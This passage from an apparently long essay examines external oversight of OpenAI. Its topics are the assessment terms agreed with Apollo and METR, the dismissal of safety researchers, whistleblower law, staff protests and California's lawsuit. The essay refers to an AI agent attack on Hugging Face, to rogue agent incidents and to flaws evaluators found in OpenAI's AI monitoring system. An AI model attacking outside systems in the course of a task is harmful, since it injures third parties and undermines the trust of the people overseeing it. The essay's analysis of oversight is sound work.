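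Apollo has published the most detailed terms. OpenAI may withhold information for technical or security reasons or to protect its intellectual property, but not merely because it is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its reports, but Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish something it learned from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so.

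An earlier pilot had worse terms. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received a 61-page report while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose any removals. AI companies have reason to be cautious, because an assessor who has seen their methods may later work for a rival.

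Under Apollo's terms, its remedy in a dispute with OpenAI is to go public. That may work when OpenAI needs the public's trust, but a reader who learns that OpenAI withheld a document can't tell whether it contained a trade secret or bad news. An arbitrator acceptable to both sides could read the document in confidence and say which it was.

OpenAI's control over interviews may matter more than its control over documents. Suppose 5 employees in a department of 100 know about a serious problem. An assessor who interviews 10 people at random has a 42 per cent chance of meeting at least one of them. If the company chooses the 10 and leaves out those 5, even for innocent reasons, the chance is zero. If any employee can approach the assessor in confidence, only one of the 5 has to decide to speak. But when an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to tell OpenAI before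 they discuss anything of substance. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list.

Money can also affect an assessor's independence. Zvi says The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. He takes the refusal as a good sign about Goodfire's motives, though he thinks its assessment looks much like contract work. All four organisations presumably want to be invited back, and only OpenAI can invite them, so they depend on it much as NASA's safety staff depended on the shuttle programme.

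OpenAI also depends on its assessors to some extent, because a favourable report from an assessor nobody trusts would be of little use to it. METR's account of the Hugging Face attack was unflattering, but OpenAI has hired METR again. A longer agreement that the company couldn't cancel after a bad report would make the assessors more independent, but it wouldn't let them stop a training run. Transluce and OpenAI plan a second assessment early in 2027 that will look at how test results affect release decisions, so outsiders may soon know more about how those decisions are made.

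### Employees who object

Employees often see a problem before the board or an assessor does. Their objections are feedback in Leveson's sense, and a company that punishes employees for objecting loses information about its own hazards.

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Korbak and two other safety researchers, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been METR's main technical contact during its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reports his account that OpenAI told him verbally it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, and gave him no details. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni said OpenAI had accused him of talking too much to outside safety groups. He denied leaking OpenAI's intellectual property.

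Three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired addressed an open letter to its directors and oversight bodies, including the Safety Advisory Group, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. OpenAI replied that an investigation had found violations of its rules on sensitive information, and a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. It said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns.

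Outsiders can't settle this dispute without the investigation's findings. The researchers may have shared something they shouldn't have, and OpenAI has a legitimate interest in protecting its secrets. But colleagues who don't know what was off limits may say much less than they're allowed to. That would weaken the embedded assessments, which depend on frank conversations with staff. Without discussing any individual, OpenAI could publish examples of what employees may tell an assessor.

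### What the law protects

Whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, but many of AI's dangers don't involve breaking the law. Current and former AI company employees made this objection in a 2024 open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Until May 2024, OpenAI's contracts included clauses under which former employees could lose their stock options if they didn't stay silent. The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models* reports Altman saying that the company had removed the clauses.

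California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which took effect in January 2026, partly fills this gap. It protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken the law. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report.

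The whistleblower protection is narrow. A product engineer who happens to notice a danger may not be covered. The protection applies to reports made to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, but not to reports made to an outside evaluator such as METR. A catastrophic risk means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident, so a worrying near miss might not qualify. Covering reports to approved assessors would be a simple improvement.

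### Resignations and collective pressure

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned publicly in September 2026, writing that his company and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". The Irish Times reports that colleagues at Anthropic had been saying similar things in a private group chat. "Jacob took the group chat public," one of them wrote. Employees at several companies then urged their executives to pause development.

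Amodei published his call to pace the frontier four days after Coxon resigned. Coxon's protest may have hastened it, but the summer's incidents had already put Amodei under pressure, and a 3,800-word essay may take longer than four days to write. Employees who resign also give up any further influence inside the company, so they can protest this way only once.

Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, presented the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff as an alternative. The group wants to help workers act together to hold companies to their safety commitments, and she encouraged those who stay to consider how to use their leverage. Companies find it harder to retaliate against many employees at once, as OpenAI's staff showed in 2023 when they forced the board to take Altman back. Wang, one of the dismissed researchers, was among 1,386 people who signed a petition asking the American government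 to pace AI development. She guessed that this was 8 to 10 per cent of all employees at the leading companies. That many people could interrupt a training run by refusing to work on it, but signing a petition is much easier than risking a job and valuable shares.

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 24 November, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the companies. The sources said many employees no longer believed the strongest unreleased models could be released safely. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted to stop training new models altogether. Several feared executives would put profit first.

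OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility begins during training. The spokesperson added that Anthropic might hold back even if doing so had downsides.

Two dozen sources is a large number for a news story, and people who could lose their jobs have good reason to stay anonymous. But readers can't check how close each source was to the models, whether several were repeating the same rumour, or how many of their colleagues disagree. People who are alarmed are also more likely to talk to a reporter. The article is good evidence of a serious debate, but not of how widely employees share these fears. An anonymous survey of all research staff, run by an outside organisation, could measure that.

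The article also describes a possible way around the release gates. Some people suggest that companies should keep their strongest models to themselves and sell only what the models produce. This would make the public safer from misuse, but a model that writes a company's code and runs its experiments can do harm even if no customer uses it. OpenAI's framework already covers some agents that the company uses only internally, and all development at the Critical level. If companies stop releasing their best models, these provisions will matter more than the release gates.

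### California's lawsuit

A government can also try to stop a company's work. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents, at least 80 in all by his count. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports his claim that the attack was the predictable result of a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. Hindustan Times' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that he wants a court to order OpenAI to develop and test its models safely.

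OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has found, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). It pointed to the technical report it had published, the independent report it had commissioned and the safeguards it had strengthened. No court has yet tested the allegations.

If Bonta wins, a judge could forbid work that OpenAI's own leadership had approved, which no assessor or advisory group can do. But Bonta filed the suit four months after the attack, and a judge would need expert help to decide what safe testing of an AI model requires. The facts may also be hard to get. Bonta alleges in the complaint that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages.
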